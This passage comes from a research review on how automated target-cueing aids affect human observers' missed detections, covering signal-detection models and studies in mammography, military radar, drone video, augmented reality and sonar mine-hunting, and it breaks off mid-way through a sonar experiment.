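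The squares reduced misses, but only for the faintest Ts. Eye tracking showed that people who missed a faint T without squares had generally never looked directly at it, while those who missed it with squares had usually looked very near it and moved on. The squares also made each look shorter, which we would not expect if they helped people process each letter more deeply. A second experiment also found fewer misses only for the faintest Ts. Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025) state their conclusion in the title of their conference paper, *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*.

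This is consistent with selective marks making unmarked targets easier to miss. If a cue helps mainly by directing the eyes, a box on one vehicle doesn't help people find the vehicle next to it and may draw looks away from it. The experiment with squares did not test this directly, because the squares marked every letter equally.

The experiment also shows that directing people's eyes to a target doesn't ensure that they notice it. According to *Fixated but Failed to See*, a 2026 conference paper, the chance that people look straight at a target and fail to report it has ranged from 2 to 34 per cent across studies, depending on how conspicuous and common the target is and how precisely people know what they are looking for. The targets that a detector misses are often inconspicuous, rare and only vaguely known to the people looking for them.

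### Unexpected threats

A soldier usually has to watch for several kinds of target at once, and the most dangerous may be one that the detector can't recognise. In 1999 Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull studied this with head-mounted displays. The display cued ordinary targets, and a less expected target of higher priority sometimes appeared without a cue. Cueing helped people find the ordinary targets, but they detected the high-priority ones less often. Researchers call this attentional tunnelling, in which people focus on one place or task for so long that they neglect others that matter.

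Yeh and Wickens went on to study what strengthens the effect. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (2000), 16 military personnel looked for camouflaged targets in terrain while doing a second task, with cues of varying reliability and scenes of varying detail. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) summarise this line of research in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*. They report that when cues were 85 per cent reliable, soldiers did better with an arrow in a headset than with a cue on a hand-held screen when the cue was right, and worse when it pointed at the wrong thing. Cueing in the headset also reduced their detection of uncued high-priority threats.

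Warden and her co-authors then found much the same in a room containing 48 objects. They tested 56 participants and gave one group cues that were wrong on 17 per cent of trials. Cues that showed where the target was, an arrow or a small map, worked better than a picture of the target. But the most effective cue was also the one people were most likely to follow blindly when it was wrong. Following a wrong cue is a commission error, but it also makes people miss the real target, because someone who accepts the wrong object stops looking for the right one.

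Later evidence on unexpected targets is weaker. Warden's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, reports three experiments, one on a desktop screen, one in an augmented-reality headset and one in virtual reality. In each, people searched for a routine target, which sometimes had a cue, and for a less expected high-priority target, which never did. Cueing improved accuracy in all three experiments, by two-thirds of a standard deviation to one standard deviation. People made more errors on the high-priority target when the routine one had a cue, but the difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation and was not significant in any experiment.

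Pooling the experiments did not make the effect significant either. With a single cue, the plausible range for the change in errors ran from a 2-percentage-point decrease to a 10-point increase. Three results in the predicted direction would happen by chance one time in eight, so the consistency Warden points to adds little evidence. High-priority targets appeared on few trials, so the experiments could easily have missed a real increase of a few points, but they make a very large one unlikely under these conditions. Researchers' scepticism can't explain the difference from the 1999 results, since Wickens worked on the original experiments and co-supervised the dissertation.

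### How a repeated surprise stops being one

A Flinders University project supported by Australia's defence research agency suggests one reason for the discrepancy. Oren Griffiths, who worked on the project, explained in the university's *Fire-power for the mind in warfare* (2020) that people who miss a target in such situations are as likely to have looked at it as people who notice it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else.

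For a doctoral thesis, *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, Nicoll (2024) adapted classic tests of inattentional blindness into a video game. Players acted as military guards, watching a scene and clicking on any threat they saw. Some threats appeared often and, in some conditions, had cues. A rare kind of threat never had a cue, and Nicoll measured inattentional blindness as the share of these rare threats that players missed.

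In the first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and each player had equal numbers of trials with and without cues. The cues always marked the frequent threats correctly and helped players with them. Players tended to miss more of the rare threats with cues, but the difference was not reliable. This is close to Warden's result.

In the second experiment the rare threat appeared only once per player, and each player had no cues, informative cues or uninformative cues. Both kinds of cue led more players to miss the rare threat. The third experiment repeated this in virtual reality. Informative cues again drew players' attention away from the rare threat, but players with uninformative cues did about as well as those with none. Nicoll attributes the harm from uninformative cues to visual clutter, which would depend on the scene.

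The first two experiments probably gave different results because a threat stops being unexpected once it has appeared a few times. Players who have seen the rare character know that it exists and keep some attention free for it. The first experiment also tested each player in every condition, while the second tested each in only one, so this change may have contributed to the difference. But the explanation also fits Warden's experiments, in which people knew that a high-priority target might appear and searched for it repeatedly.

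This makes detection aids harder to test. An experimenter who shows each person a rare target once gets only one yes or no from each, so measuring a miss rate takes a great many people. Showing it to each person 20 times takes far fewer people, but it teaches them to look for the target and probably makes the aid seem safer than it will be for a crew that meets the target for the first time.

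## How the absence of a cue is read as evidence

When a good detector leaves an image unmarked, the image is less likely to contain a target than it was before. Suppose that 1 per cent of images contain a target, and that the detector has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Among 10,000 images, 100 contain a target, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 images without a target and leaves the other 8,910 unflagged. The 8,920 unflagged images therefore include 10 with a target, or about one in 890, compared with one in 100 before the detector ran.

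The absence of a cue multiplies the odds of a target by the miss rate divided by the correct-rejection rate. Here that is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth. A cue multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine, but even then only about one flagged item in 12 contains a target.

An analyst who ignored the absence of a flag would be wasting information. The analyst can also look at the item, and has to combine what they see with the detector's result.

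### One criterion after a cue, a stricter one after silence

In 1985, D. E. Robinson and Robert Sorkin proposed the contingent-criterion model. The detector judges first, and the person then examines the item, applying a lenient criterion after a cue and a strict one when there is no cue. The person's sensitivity stays the same, but they need more evidence before calling an unflagged item a target. Sorkin and Woods's *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985) used signal detection theory to analyse people who work this way on flight decks and in power-plant control rooms.

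The best criterion depends on p, the probability that the item is a target given the detector's output. If misses and false alarms are equally costly, the person should say "target" only when what they see is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target, where β = (1 − p)/p. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the steps from there to a hit rate:

c = ln β ÷ d′

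hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ is the reverse of z and turns a distance along the bell curve back into a proportion.

Suppose a person with a d′ of 2 uses the detector described above, half the items are targets, and the person's errors are independent of the detector's. Without the detector, the best c is 0, which gives a hit rate of Φ(1), or 84 per cent, and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent. When the detector is silent, p is 0.1, so β is 9 and c is 1.10. The hit rate on unflagged targets is then Φ(−0.10), or 46 per cent, and the false-alarm rate on unflagged non-targets is 1.8 per cent. When the detector gives a cue, c is −1.10, the hit rate is 98 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 54 per cent.

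| Out of 1,000 items | Person alone | Ideal person with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found among the 450 flagged | 379 | 442 |
| Targets found among the 50 unflagged | 42 | 23 |
| False alarms on the 50 flagged non-targets | 8 | 27 |
| False alarms on the 450 unflagged non-targets | 71 | 8 |
| Overall hit rate | 84% | 93% |
| Overall false-alarm rate | 16% | 7% |

The ideal person misses 19 targets that they would have found alone, and all 19 count as omission errors. If they judged unflagged items as they would without the aid, they would find those 19 targets but make 63 more false alarms, raising their total errors from 70 to about 114. Using the aid well therefore means making some omission errors.

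The ideal hit rate on unflagged targets falls more when the person is worse at seeing the targets. It falls only from 98 to 93 per cent with a d′ of 4, but from 69 to about 4 per cent with a d′ of 1, because someone who can barely tell targets from non-targets should almost always go along with the detector.

The example doesn't depend on even odds, which are unrealistic for most surveillance. If 1 per cent of items are targets and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two cancel out and every percentage stays the same. The assumption of independent errors matters more, because people and detectors tend to miss the same targets. The detector's silence then gives the person less information beyond what they have already seen, so the ideal person should tighten the criterion by less than in the model.

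### Telling a stricter criterion from a shorter search

A person who misses an unflagged target may have seen it and wanted more evidence, or may never have looked at it properly. The miss is the same in either case, but the false alarm rates differ. Suppose the person in the example keeps the old criterion but examines only 55 per cent of the unflagged items. They will again find 46 per cent of the unflagged targets, but they will raise false alarms on 8.7 per cent of the unflagged non-targets, almost five times the rate under the stricter criterion. Measured on the unflagged items, d′ is 2 for the person who looks at everything and about 1.3 for the one who doesn't.

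Researchers therefore need to compare unflagged targets with unflagged non-targets, rather than pool all the trials on which the aid was wrong. The ideal person in the example finds 46 per cent of the targets the detector missed and raises false alarms on 54 per cent of the non-targets it flagged, so their d′ on those trials is slightly below zero even though they are using the aid perfectly. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that d′ was lower when the aid's output was incorrect than when there was no aid. People may have looked less carefully, but following a usually reliable aid can also lower d′ on these trials.

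Eye movements and response times help to separate the two causes, as they did with the air traffic controllers who looked at the radar less. The difficulty of the judgement also helps. Skitka's students only had to see that a pointer was in a red zone, which is so easy that, under the model, the detector's silence should lower the hit rate only slightly. Most of the aided students' misses must therefore have come from not looking.

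Looking less can also be a sensible choice when time is short, as quitting early was for many of the people searching for a T. But saving time on unflagged items and reducing false alarms are separate benefits, and an organisation may want only one of them.

### Cancers without a mark

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, followed up a British trial in which 50 professional film readers had examined 180 cases with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The software had made no significant difference to the readers' average performance. But in individual decisions, the researchers found that readers who had been unsure about a healthy case without the software tended to move towards "no recall" with it. They suspected that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance.

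The trial had too few cancers that the software missed to show how this affected patients with the disease. The researchers therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, put marks only in the wrong place on 11, and left nine unmarked. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the software's output. They found so few cancers that the researchers then asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without it.

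| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers recalled, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers recalled, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases recalled, with marks | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy cases recalled, no marks | 6% | 12% |

Six experienced readers then reviewed the cancers, and the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the films. Four of these were among the nine unmarked cancers. Leaving those four out raises the detection rates for unmarked cancers to 33 per cent with the software and 54 per cent without it. Excluding them may be too cautious, because the figures imply that unaided readers recalled them about a third of the time, far more often than unmarked healthy cases. Something on the films may therefore have looked abnormal.

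The readers with the software missed more unmarked cancers, but they also recalled half as many unmarked healthy women, as the contingent-criterion model predicts. Using detection rates of 33 per cent with the software and 54 per cent without it, d′ on unmarked cases was about 1.1 and 1.3, and c was about 1.0 and 0.5. On these rough, pooled figures, most of the difference comes from a stricter criterion. If the four doubtful cancers are included, d′ with the software falls to 0.75, and more of the difference could come from readers looking less.

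Alberdi and colleagues thought that some readers may have paid less attention to films without marks, and that others may have seen an abnormality but reinterpreted it as harmless because the software had not marked it. The second group would have been using the software for diagnosis, although the manufacturer intended it only to draw attention to suspicious areas. The instructions make the second explanation more plausible, because they told readers to study the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output.

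A serious weakness of the comparison is that the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with the software also did worse on the correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that these readers may have been stricter anyway, and that the software caused only part of the 25-point gap.

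Even a perfectly rational reader would have done badly, because an unmarked case was more likely to be cancer in the new set than in the original trial. Each 60-case set in the trial had only one or two unmarked cancers, against six to 11 unmarked healthy cases. The new set had nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked healthy cases. The researchers deliberately hid the change so that readers would behave as they had in the trial. Only ten of the 20 readers returned the questionnaire afterwards. Four of those ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful. They were probably interpreting unmarked cases as they had in the earlier sets. Using a detector on a new kind of target creates the same problem, because the absence of a mark looks the same but no longer provides the same evidence.

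### When cues and silence deserve different amounts of trust

An aid's cues can be trustworthy when its silence is not, or the reverse. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, an experiment on students, suggested that people's trust might also have these two parts. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Joachim Meyer developed this into the distinction between compliance, the response to a cue, and reliance, the response to silence. In his analysis, people's compliance should depend on how often cues are right, and their reliance should depend on how often silence is right.

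The two conflict when a designer sets the detector's threshold, as the detector that checked 1,000 image tiles for 100 vehicles shows. The last column gives the ideal recovery rate for an analyst who has a d′ of 2, treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and would find 84 per cent of the vehicles without the detector.

| Detector's hit rate | Detector's false-alarm rate | Flagged tiles with a vehicle | Unflagged tiles with a vehicle | Ideal recovery rate |
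|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7% | 77% | 1 in 19 | 75% |
| 80% | 10% | 47% | 1 in 42 | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 33% | 1 in 73 | 48% |
| 99% | 58% | 16% | about 1 in 380 | 19% |

As the threshold falls, a cue becomes weaker evidence that a vehicle is present, and the absence of a cue becomes stronger evidence that there is none. The ideal analyst finds a smaller share of the vehicles the detector misses, because there are fewer of them among the unflagged tiles. Lowering the threshold is still worthwhile because the detector and the ideal analyst together overlook fewer vehicles. At a hit rate of 80 per cent they overlook eight of the 20 vehicles the detector misses, and at 90 per cent they overlook five of the ten.

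An aid prone to false alarms should make people comply less and rely more, and an aid prone to misses should do the opposite. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested this with 39 student pilots. Each flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, searched the camera image for small camouflaged objects, and watched a set of gauges for ten system failures. One group had no aid, and another had an auditory alert that was always right. The other two groups had unreliable alerts. One alert gave three false alarms and missed one of the ten failures, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three. The researchers told these two groups which kind of error to expect but not how often.

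| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time to first look at the gauges after an alert (or, with no aid, a failure) | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures behaved as Meyer's distinction predicts. They responded to alerts as quickly as pilots with a perfect aid, but they did not trust silence from their aid and looked at the gauges even more than pilots with no aid. The extra looking helped little, since they detected only 58 per cent of failures when busy. The gaze figures come from quieter periods, so they don't show where these pilots were looking when they missed failures.

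Pilots with frequent false alarms were slow to respond to alerts, as expected. Once they looked, they seem to have taken about seven seconds longer than pilots with a perfect aid to check that the alert was real. Although their aid missed only one failure in ten, they looked at the gauges about as much as pilots with no aid. False alarms had apparently weakened reliance on the aid's silence as well as compliance with its alerts, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to a general distrust of the system. With about ten pilots in each group, several of the differences were only marginally significant.

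Earlier drone simulations by Dixon and Wickens had suggested that false alarms affect compliance and misses affect reliance, more or less separately. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found instead that false alarms damaged both, while misses damaged only reliance. Aids prone to false alarms hurt performance on the monitored task more than aids prone to misses did, and hurt the pilots' other work at least as much.

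Weaker reliance might reduce omission errors, since people who distrust a detector's silence look at the raw data more, but the drone pilots show that it has a drawback. While busy, those with frequent false alarms missed more than half the failures, although nearly all the failures had set off an alert.

The pattern may also depend on the person. At the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, had 24 students act as a tank gunner while controlling a ground robot and answering questions. An aid pointed to hostile soldiers by vibrating against the student's abdomen and showing a dot on the screen. For half the students, the aid cued all ten hostile targets in each scenario but also gave eight false alarms. For the others, it gave no false alarms but cued only two of the ten targets.

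The absence of a cue from the second aid meant almost nothing, because the aid also gave no cue for 80 per cent of the targets. Students using this aid found 50 to 61 per cent of the hostile targets, depending on what they had to do with the robot. Even if they found both cued targets every time, they must have found 38 to 51 per cent of the eight uncued ones. Students using the first aid could in principle have found every target by checking every cue, but they found only 55 to 78 per cent.

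Chen and Terrence also gave the students a questionnaire on how well they could focus and switch their attention. High scorers did better with the aid that missed targets, because they kept searching for themselves, and worse with the one that gave false alarms, because they ignored many of its cues. Low scorers did better with the false-alarm-prone aid, because they followed its cues, and worse with the other, because they relied too much on its silence. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed about which kind of error is worse. But splitting 24 people by aid and score leaves about six in each group, so the explanation needs a larger test.

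The students also had to report civilians, whom neither aid ever cued. They found 32 to 44 per cent with the aid prone to false alarms and 41 to 58 per cent with the one that missed targets. This fits the idea that people keep looking at the scene when they don't trust the absence of a cue. Chen and Terrence report that only the high scorers showed this advantage, but their test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.08, which does not reach the significance they state.

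### How far real users fall short of the ideal

Jason McCarley and his colleagues have measured how close people come to ideal performance when their only task is to judge. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments, each with about 40 people, who looked at images made of blue and orange dots and judged which colour was more common. The task was hard because the split was 52 to 48 per cent. On some trials, people first saw the answer of an aid that they knew was right 93 per cent of the time.

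People working alone were right about 84 per cent of the time. With the aid they were right about 90 per cent of the time, which is less than they would have achieved by copying the aid without looking at the images. The contingent-criterion model with ideal settings predicted a d′ about 0.7 higher than they reached. Adding a number that showed how strong the aid's evidence was made no difference, and neither did awarding points for correct answers.

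People shifted their criterion toward the aid's verdict, but only about half as far as they should have. As a result, they caught more of the aid's errors than an ideal user would have when it wrongly gave the equivalent of "no target", but they also overruled it too often when it was right.

This is the opposite of what happened with the students and their gauges, because the tasks differed. Each dot image was in front of the person, who had unlimited time and nothing else to do, so nobody could miss a target by failing to look. When looking is guaranteed, people seem to give an aid's negative verdict too little weight. The very high miss rates in monitoring tasks are therefore more likely to come from lapses in looking than from giving the aid's silence too much weight as evidence. Mammography falls between the two kinds of task, since readers have to search the film and then judge what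 they find, and the results there fit a mixture of both.

People also fall further short of ideal use of an aid as the aid improves. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 per cent of the time. People were close to ideal with the worst aid, because the ideal was to largely ignore it, but far from ideal with the two better ones. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), which tested 127 people, the gap was widest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Those are the conditions in which a person has most to gain from accepting an aid's silence. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of people combine their judgements far more efficiently than a person and an aid do.

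A general instruction to distrust the aid when it gives no cue could therefore backfire. It might get a person to look at a gauge they would otherwise have skipped, but it would also encourage someone already looking at a faint shape in an infrared image to overrule a detector that is usually right.

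## What observers miss in radar, infrared and sonar data

Letters, dots and gauges are simpler than the images that military observers search. In sensor data, a missile launcher can be a streak of a dozen bright pixels beside equally bright trees, and a mine can look like a rock. Researchers have tested detection aids on radar, infrared, video and sonar images, but mostly to see whether people find more targets overall. One radar experiment also scored people separately on targets without a cue.

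### Looking for a missile launcher in radar images

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force had no evidence that it had destroyed a single Iraqi mobile Scud launcher. A launcher's crew can drive away within three to five minutes of firing, so searchers have very little time. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, See, Davis and Kuperman (1997) tested whether a detector could speed up the search in images from an F-15E's radar.

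Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that an aircraft receives at successive points along its path, which gives a much sharper image than its small antenna could produce from one spot. The image looks like a map. Metal vehicles reflect radar strongly and appear bright, as do some trees. The images came from test flights over Florida in 1995. Each showed a real Scud launcher, a truck that resembled it and a smaller communications van. The launcher was about 11 pixels long in an image 480 pixels square. The vehicles stood in an open field, on a road beside a line of trees, or among scattered pines and bushes. They were never hidden, but the echoes and shadows of the pines made the third site the hardest.

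The cueing software used constant-false-alarm-rate detection, which scores each pixel by how strongly it stands out from the background around it. It then grouped neighbouring high-scoring pixels into regions. Another program was meant to judge whether each region was a vehicle, but there were too few images to train it, so the experiment went ahead without it. The software reported between 0 and 51 regions per image. See and colleagues drew white boxes around the four highest-scoring regions, because earlier studies suggested that people would not tolerate more than four false alarms. The boxes therefore marked things that stood out, whether or not they looked like vehicles.

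Twelve volunteers from an Air Force base viewed 180 images with boxes and the same 180 without, and half of the volunteers saw the images with boxes first. None had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in similar studies. They had to click on the launcher in each image and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. They knew that every image contained a launcher and that it might not be in a box, and they could switch the boxes off. In a third of the images no vehicle had a box, in a third the launcher and the truck had boxes, and in a third all three vehicles did.

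| | Open field | Tree line | Scattered pines | All sites | Time for a correct answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes (180 images) | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 5.5 s | 4.1 |
| Boxes (the same 180 images) | 94% | 83% | 62% | 79% | 5.5 s | 4.4 |
| Boxes, none on a vehicle (60) | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% | 8.3 s | 3.9 |
| Boxes on launcher and truck (60) | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% | 5.0 s | 4.7 |
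| Boxes on all three vehicles (60) | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% | 4.2 s | 4.7 |

Overall, the boxes made no difference to accuracy or speed. But when none of them was on a vehicle, people located the launcher in 71 per cent of images, compared with 79 per cent without boxes. At the tree line the figures were 61 and 80 per cent. Correct answers also took 50 per cent longer. See and colleagues concluded that people do worse with an aid whose cues are all false alarms than with no aid.

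### How much of the loss was due to the boxes

That conclusion rests on an uneven comparison, because the 71 per cent comes from 60 images and the 79 per cent from all 180. The software boxed whatever stood out most, so the images in which it boxed no vehicle were presumably those where the vehicles stood out least. People may have found the launcher harder to see in those images even without boxes. The volunteers also viewed the same 60 images without boxes, so a fair comparison was possible, but See and colleagues do not report it.

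Accuracy over all 180 images was the same with and without boxes, so any gain on the 120 images where the launcher had a box must have been cancelled by a loss twice as large per image on the other 60. If the boxes raised accuracy by four percentage points where they marked the launcher, they lowered it by eight points where they did not, which would account for the gap See and colleagues found. If the boxes did not help, they did no harm either, and the whole gap comes from differences between the images.

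Earlier experiments generally found that correct cues help, so there was probably some loss. But the images clearly differed in ways unrelated to the boxes. In the open field, people were right every time when no vehicle had a box and only 86 per cent of the time when all three did, and it is hard to see why correct boxes would lower accuracy. The 180 presentations also came from 87 original images and 11 mirror images, so some scenes must have appeared more than once, and a few difficult ones could have shifted a whole row of results.

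The evidence is weaker still because See and colleagues added this comparison after they noticed the low scores. The study had 12 people and one session of about an hour and a half, so the 71 per cent is more a reason to run a better experiment than an estimate of how many launchers a crew would miss.

The experiment also made uncued launchers easier to find than they would be in practice, because the volunteers knew that each image contained one and had to keep searching if nothing in the boxes looked right. Among the scattered pines, correct answers took 14.5 seconds when the boxes marked no vehicle, compared with 8.6 seconds when there were no boxes. In the letter search, people could answer that there was no target, and many quit early. A crew searching for launchers can also move on, and most of the images it sees contain none.

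### Confidence without accuracy

The confidence comparison is sounder because it covers the same 180 images with and without boxes. The boxes raised average confidence from 4.1 to 4.4. Among the scattered pines, they raised it from 3.1 to 3.8, although accuracy there was 62 per cent with boxes and 63 per cent without.

The most worrying result is from images of the pines in which both the launcher and the truck had boxes. Confidence was 4.3, but people located the launcher only 53 per cent of the time. Those who missed it probably clicked on the truck, which shared many features with the launcher and was also in a box. When the van had a box too, accuracy rose to 82 per cent. See and colleagues think that people trust an aid more when it marks vehicles instead of undergrowth. The briefing may also have helped, because it told the volunteers to look for three bright spots close together, which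 three clustered boxes would have marked.

See and colleagues count the extra confidence as a benefit because they prefer operators who trust their own decisions to equally accurate ones who do not. For someone choosing what to bomb, it is a drawback, because an observer who is right half the time and fairly sure of the answer is less likely to ask for a second look than an equally accurate observer who knows how often they are wrong.

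On images in which no vehicle had a box, the volunteers' confidence averaged 3.9, not significantly different from the 4.1 without boxes. It was only 2.5 among the pines, so they were least sure on the images where they did worst. A display could prompt a second look when confidence is low, but this would help only when the observer has noticed that something is wrong.

### Where the 70 per cent rule comes from

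See and colleagues thought their aid had not been good enough to help. From earlier studies they concluded that cues improve accuracy when the detector has a hit rate of at least 70 per cent and gives no more than four false alarms per image. Their detector had a hit rate of 67 per cent and gave three or four false alarms per image. The rule is a useful rough guide, but the studies behind it measured rather different things.

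The limit of four false alarms comes mainly from a 1980 experiment by Fulkerson, in which people searched radar images for missile sites, depots, convoys and armoured battalions. The aid always marked the target and also gave one, four or eight false alarms. Only the version with one false alarm was significantly better than no aid. The version with four was not significantly worse than the version with one, so Fulkerson took four as the maximum. In a 1986 radar simulation, Jauer and colleagues found a lower limit. Crews correctly designated the target 67 per cent of the time both with no aid and with an aid that gave three false alarms per image. With one false alarm they reached 90 per cent, and with none 93 per cent. One false alarm per image is the only level at which both studies found a clear benefit.

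The 70 per cent figure comes partly from opinion. In 1991 Becker, Hayes and Gorman showed people infrared (heat) images on which a detector had marked possible targets, and asked them how useful the detector would be in combat. Only detectors with a hit rate of at least 70 per cent and no more than about one false alarm per image were rated above 50 out of 100. The participants did not have to find any targets themselves.

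Several other studies asked people to say which of seven classes of ship appeared in an infrared image. In these studies, 70 per cent was the share of ships for which the aid suggested the right class, not a hit rate. In one of them, Kibbe and Weisgerber gave people between two and eight seconds to decide. The aid's suggestions improved accuracy significantly when they were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time, but not when they were right half the time. But the ship was always in view and the aid always made a suggestion, so people did not have to search and could not miss an uncued target.

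Entin, Entin and Serfaty came closer to testing omission errors in 1996. Their scenes had seven to ten black silhouettes, about half of them targets, and the aid put a square on 90 per cent of the targets. People detected more targets with the aid than without it, even when it also marked 40 per cent of the non-targets. See and colleagues' summary gives no separate result for the 10 per cent of targets without a square.

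The rule therefore describes when an aid improves total performance. Fulkerson's aid never missed a target, the ship studies had no missed targets by design, and Becker and colleagues measured approval. If a detector marks 70 per cent of targets, a designer cannot tell from the rule or these studies how many of the other 30 per cent an observer will find. A detector could meet the rule even if observers found hardly any of the targets it missed.

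### Video from several drones

Two later Air Force experiments also found that cues did not improve accuracy. In 1998 Janson, See and colleagues had people locate targets in infrared images, and cues again raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Carretta, Patzek and colleagues (2009), in *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles*, describe that result and report their own experiment, in which 18 people at an Air Force base watched simulated video from one, two or four small drones.

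The camera in each five-minute video passed over 250 parked vehicles, and participants had to find the ten sport-utility vehicles with an open tailgate. One group had no aid. A second group had an aid that marked nine of the ten targets and two other vehicles, and a third had one that marked six targets and five other vehicles. The three groups found practically the same share of targets, at 95.2 per cent without an aid, 94.4 per cent with the better aid and 94.6 per cent with the worse one. The aids did not reduce the workload participants reported either.

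Carretta and colleagues do not report how many unmarked targets people found, but their totals give a minimum. The worse aid left 40 per cent of the targets unmarked, and people using it missed 5.4 per cent of all targets. Even if all those misses were unmarked targets, people found at least 86 per cent of the unmarked ones. When they watched four videos at once, the minimum was 74 per cent. This is good evidence that people using a poor aid on an easy task keep searching for themselves.

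The totals show much less about the better aid, which left only 10 per cent of the targets unmarked. With four videos, people using it missed 8.75 per cent of all targets. They could have found any share of the unmarked targets from 12.5 per cent upwards, because some of the targets they missed may have been marked. The better an aid is, the less its total score shows about the targets it misses, although people are most likely to rely on a good aid.

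The task was also too easy to show much difference. Carretta and colleagues say they should have done more testing beforehand to find a suitable difficulty. In their earlier experiment, which used real video from a small drone, people with no aid found only about 75 per cent of the targets. Their other explanation is that the marks appeared in the videos themselves, so someone watching four screens still had to scan all four to see them. A sound pointing to one screen might save effort, but it would also give people a reason to stop looking at the other three.

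### Tanks without an icon

The clearest evidence that people can make up for an aid's misses comes from simulated augmented reality. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) showed 140 students and online workers pictures of grassland with trees and houses, and asked them to click on every tank. A floating icon of a tank marked possible targets. One group saw some tanks without icons, while the other saw icons on every tank but also on some houses. The share of correct marks varied from 25 to 100 per cent between blocks of nine pictures.

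People never missed more tanks with the aid than they had without it, even when 27 of the 36 tanks in a block had no icon. As the aid got worse, people searched longer and reported more mental fatigue, and Monfort and colleagues infer that they were compensating for the aid's omissions. De Visser and Parasuraman had similarly reported in 2011 that people performed better with an aid that missed as many as 70 per cent of targets than with no aid.

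People whose aid put false icons on houses were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people whose aid left tanks unmarked. These were not omission errors, because the aid had marked every tank they missed. The more houses the aid marked, the less time they spent on each picture and the less effort they reported. Monfort and colleagues suggest that they gave up. The two groups trusted their aids about equally, so asking people how much they trusted their aid would not have shown which one led to more misses.

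The result is convincing evidence about missing icons at the low end of the range. Three-quarters of the tanks there had no icon, so the total miss rate mostly measures misses of unmarked tanks. It is less convincing at 85 per cent, where only six of the 36 tanks had no icon and better detection of the marked tanks could hide much worse detection of the unmarked ones.

The experiment also made compensation easy. The tanks stood in full view, there was no time limit, and the researchers told participants that some of the aids would be worse than others. During training, everyone used an aid that was right only 25 per cent of the time. People also did the block without icons first, so practice may have improved their later scores and hidden some harm. Monfort and colleagues accept that people might compensate less well when trees hide part of a tank or the search is otherwise harder.

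Monfort's participants compensated for poor aids, while people searching for letters stopped searching early when the aid's circles were usually right. The combination that most needs testing is therefore a mostly correct aid with difficult images, which neither Monfort's study of tanks nor Carretta's study of parked vehicles tested.

### What sonar operators look at

In mine-hunting, a ship or an underwater drone uses sonar, sending sound pulses to either side and recording the echoes from the seabed. Software turns the echoes into a long strip of image, seen as if from above. An object on the bottom appears as a bright patch with a dark shadow behind it, where the sound could not reach. The operator scrolls along the strip, adjusting brightness, zooming in and measuring anything suspicious. Rocks, fish traps and wreckage can produce similar patches and shadows, and operators often go through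 an entire data set that contains no mines.

Passive sonar only listens. Its display typically plots sound over time, with direction or pitch along one axis and a new row added every few moments. A distant ship appears as a faint line that persists from row to row while the noise around it changes. A mine on the seabed looks the same however long the operator takes, but the ship's line forms gradually, so a miss may begin as a delay in noticing it.

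Automated aids can support both mine-hunters and passive-sonar operators, but the experiments on unmarked targets described below all used images of the seabed. A mine-hunter can check a patch of seabed again, while a passive-sonar operator has to keep up with sounds as they arrive, so results from mine-hunting may not apply to passive sonar.

### Students looking for mines

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated…* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 70 students at Dalhousie University in Canada, which Knocton's 2020 thesis there also covers. The researchers inserted an artificial mine into half of a set of real sonar images. The students clicked on the mine or on a button marked "no mine". In some blocks, an aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

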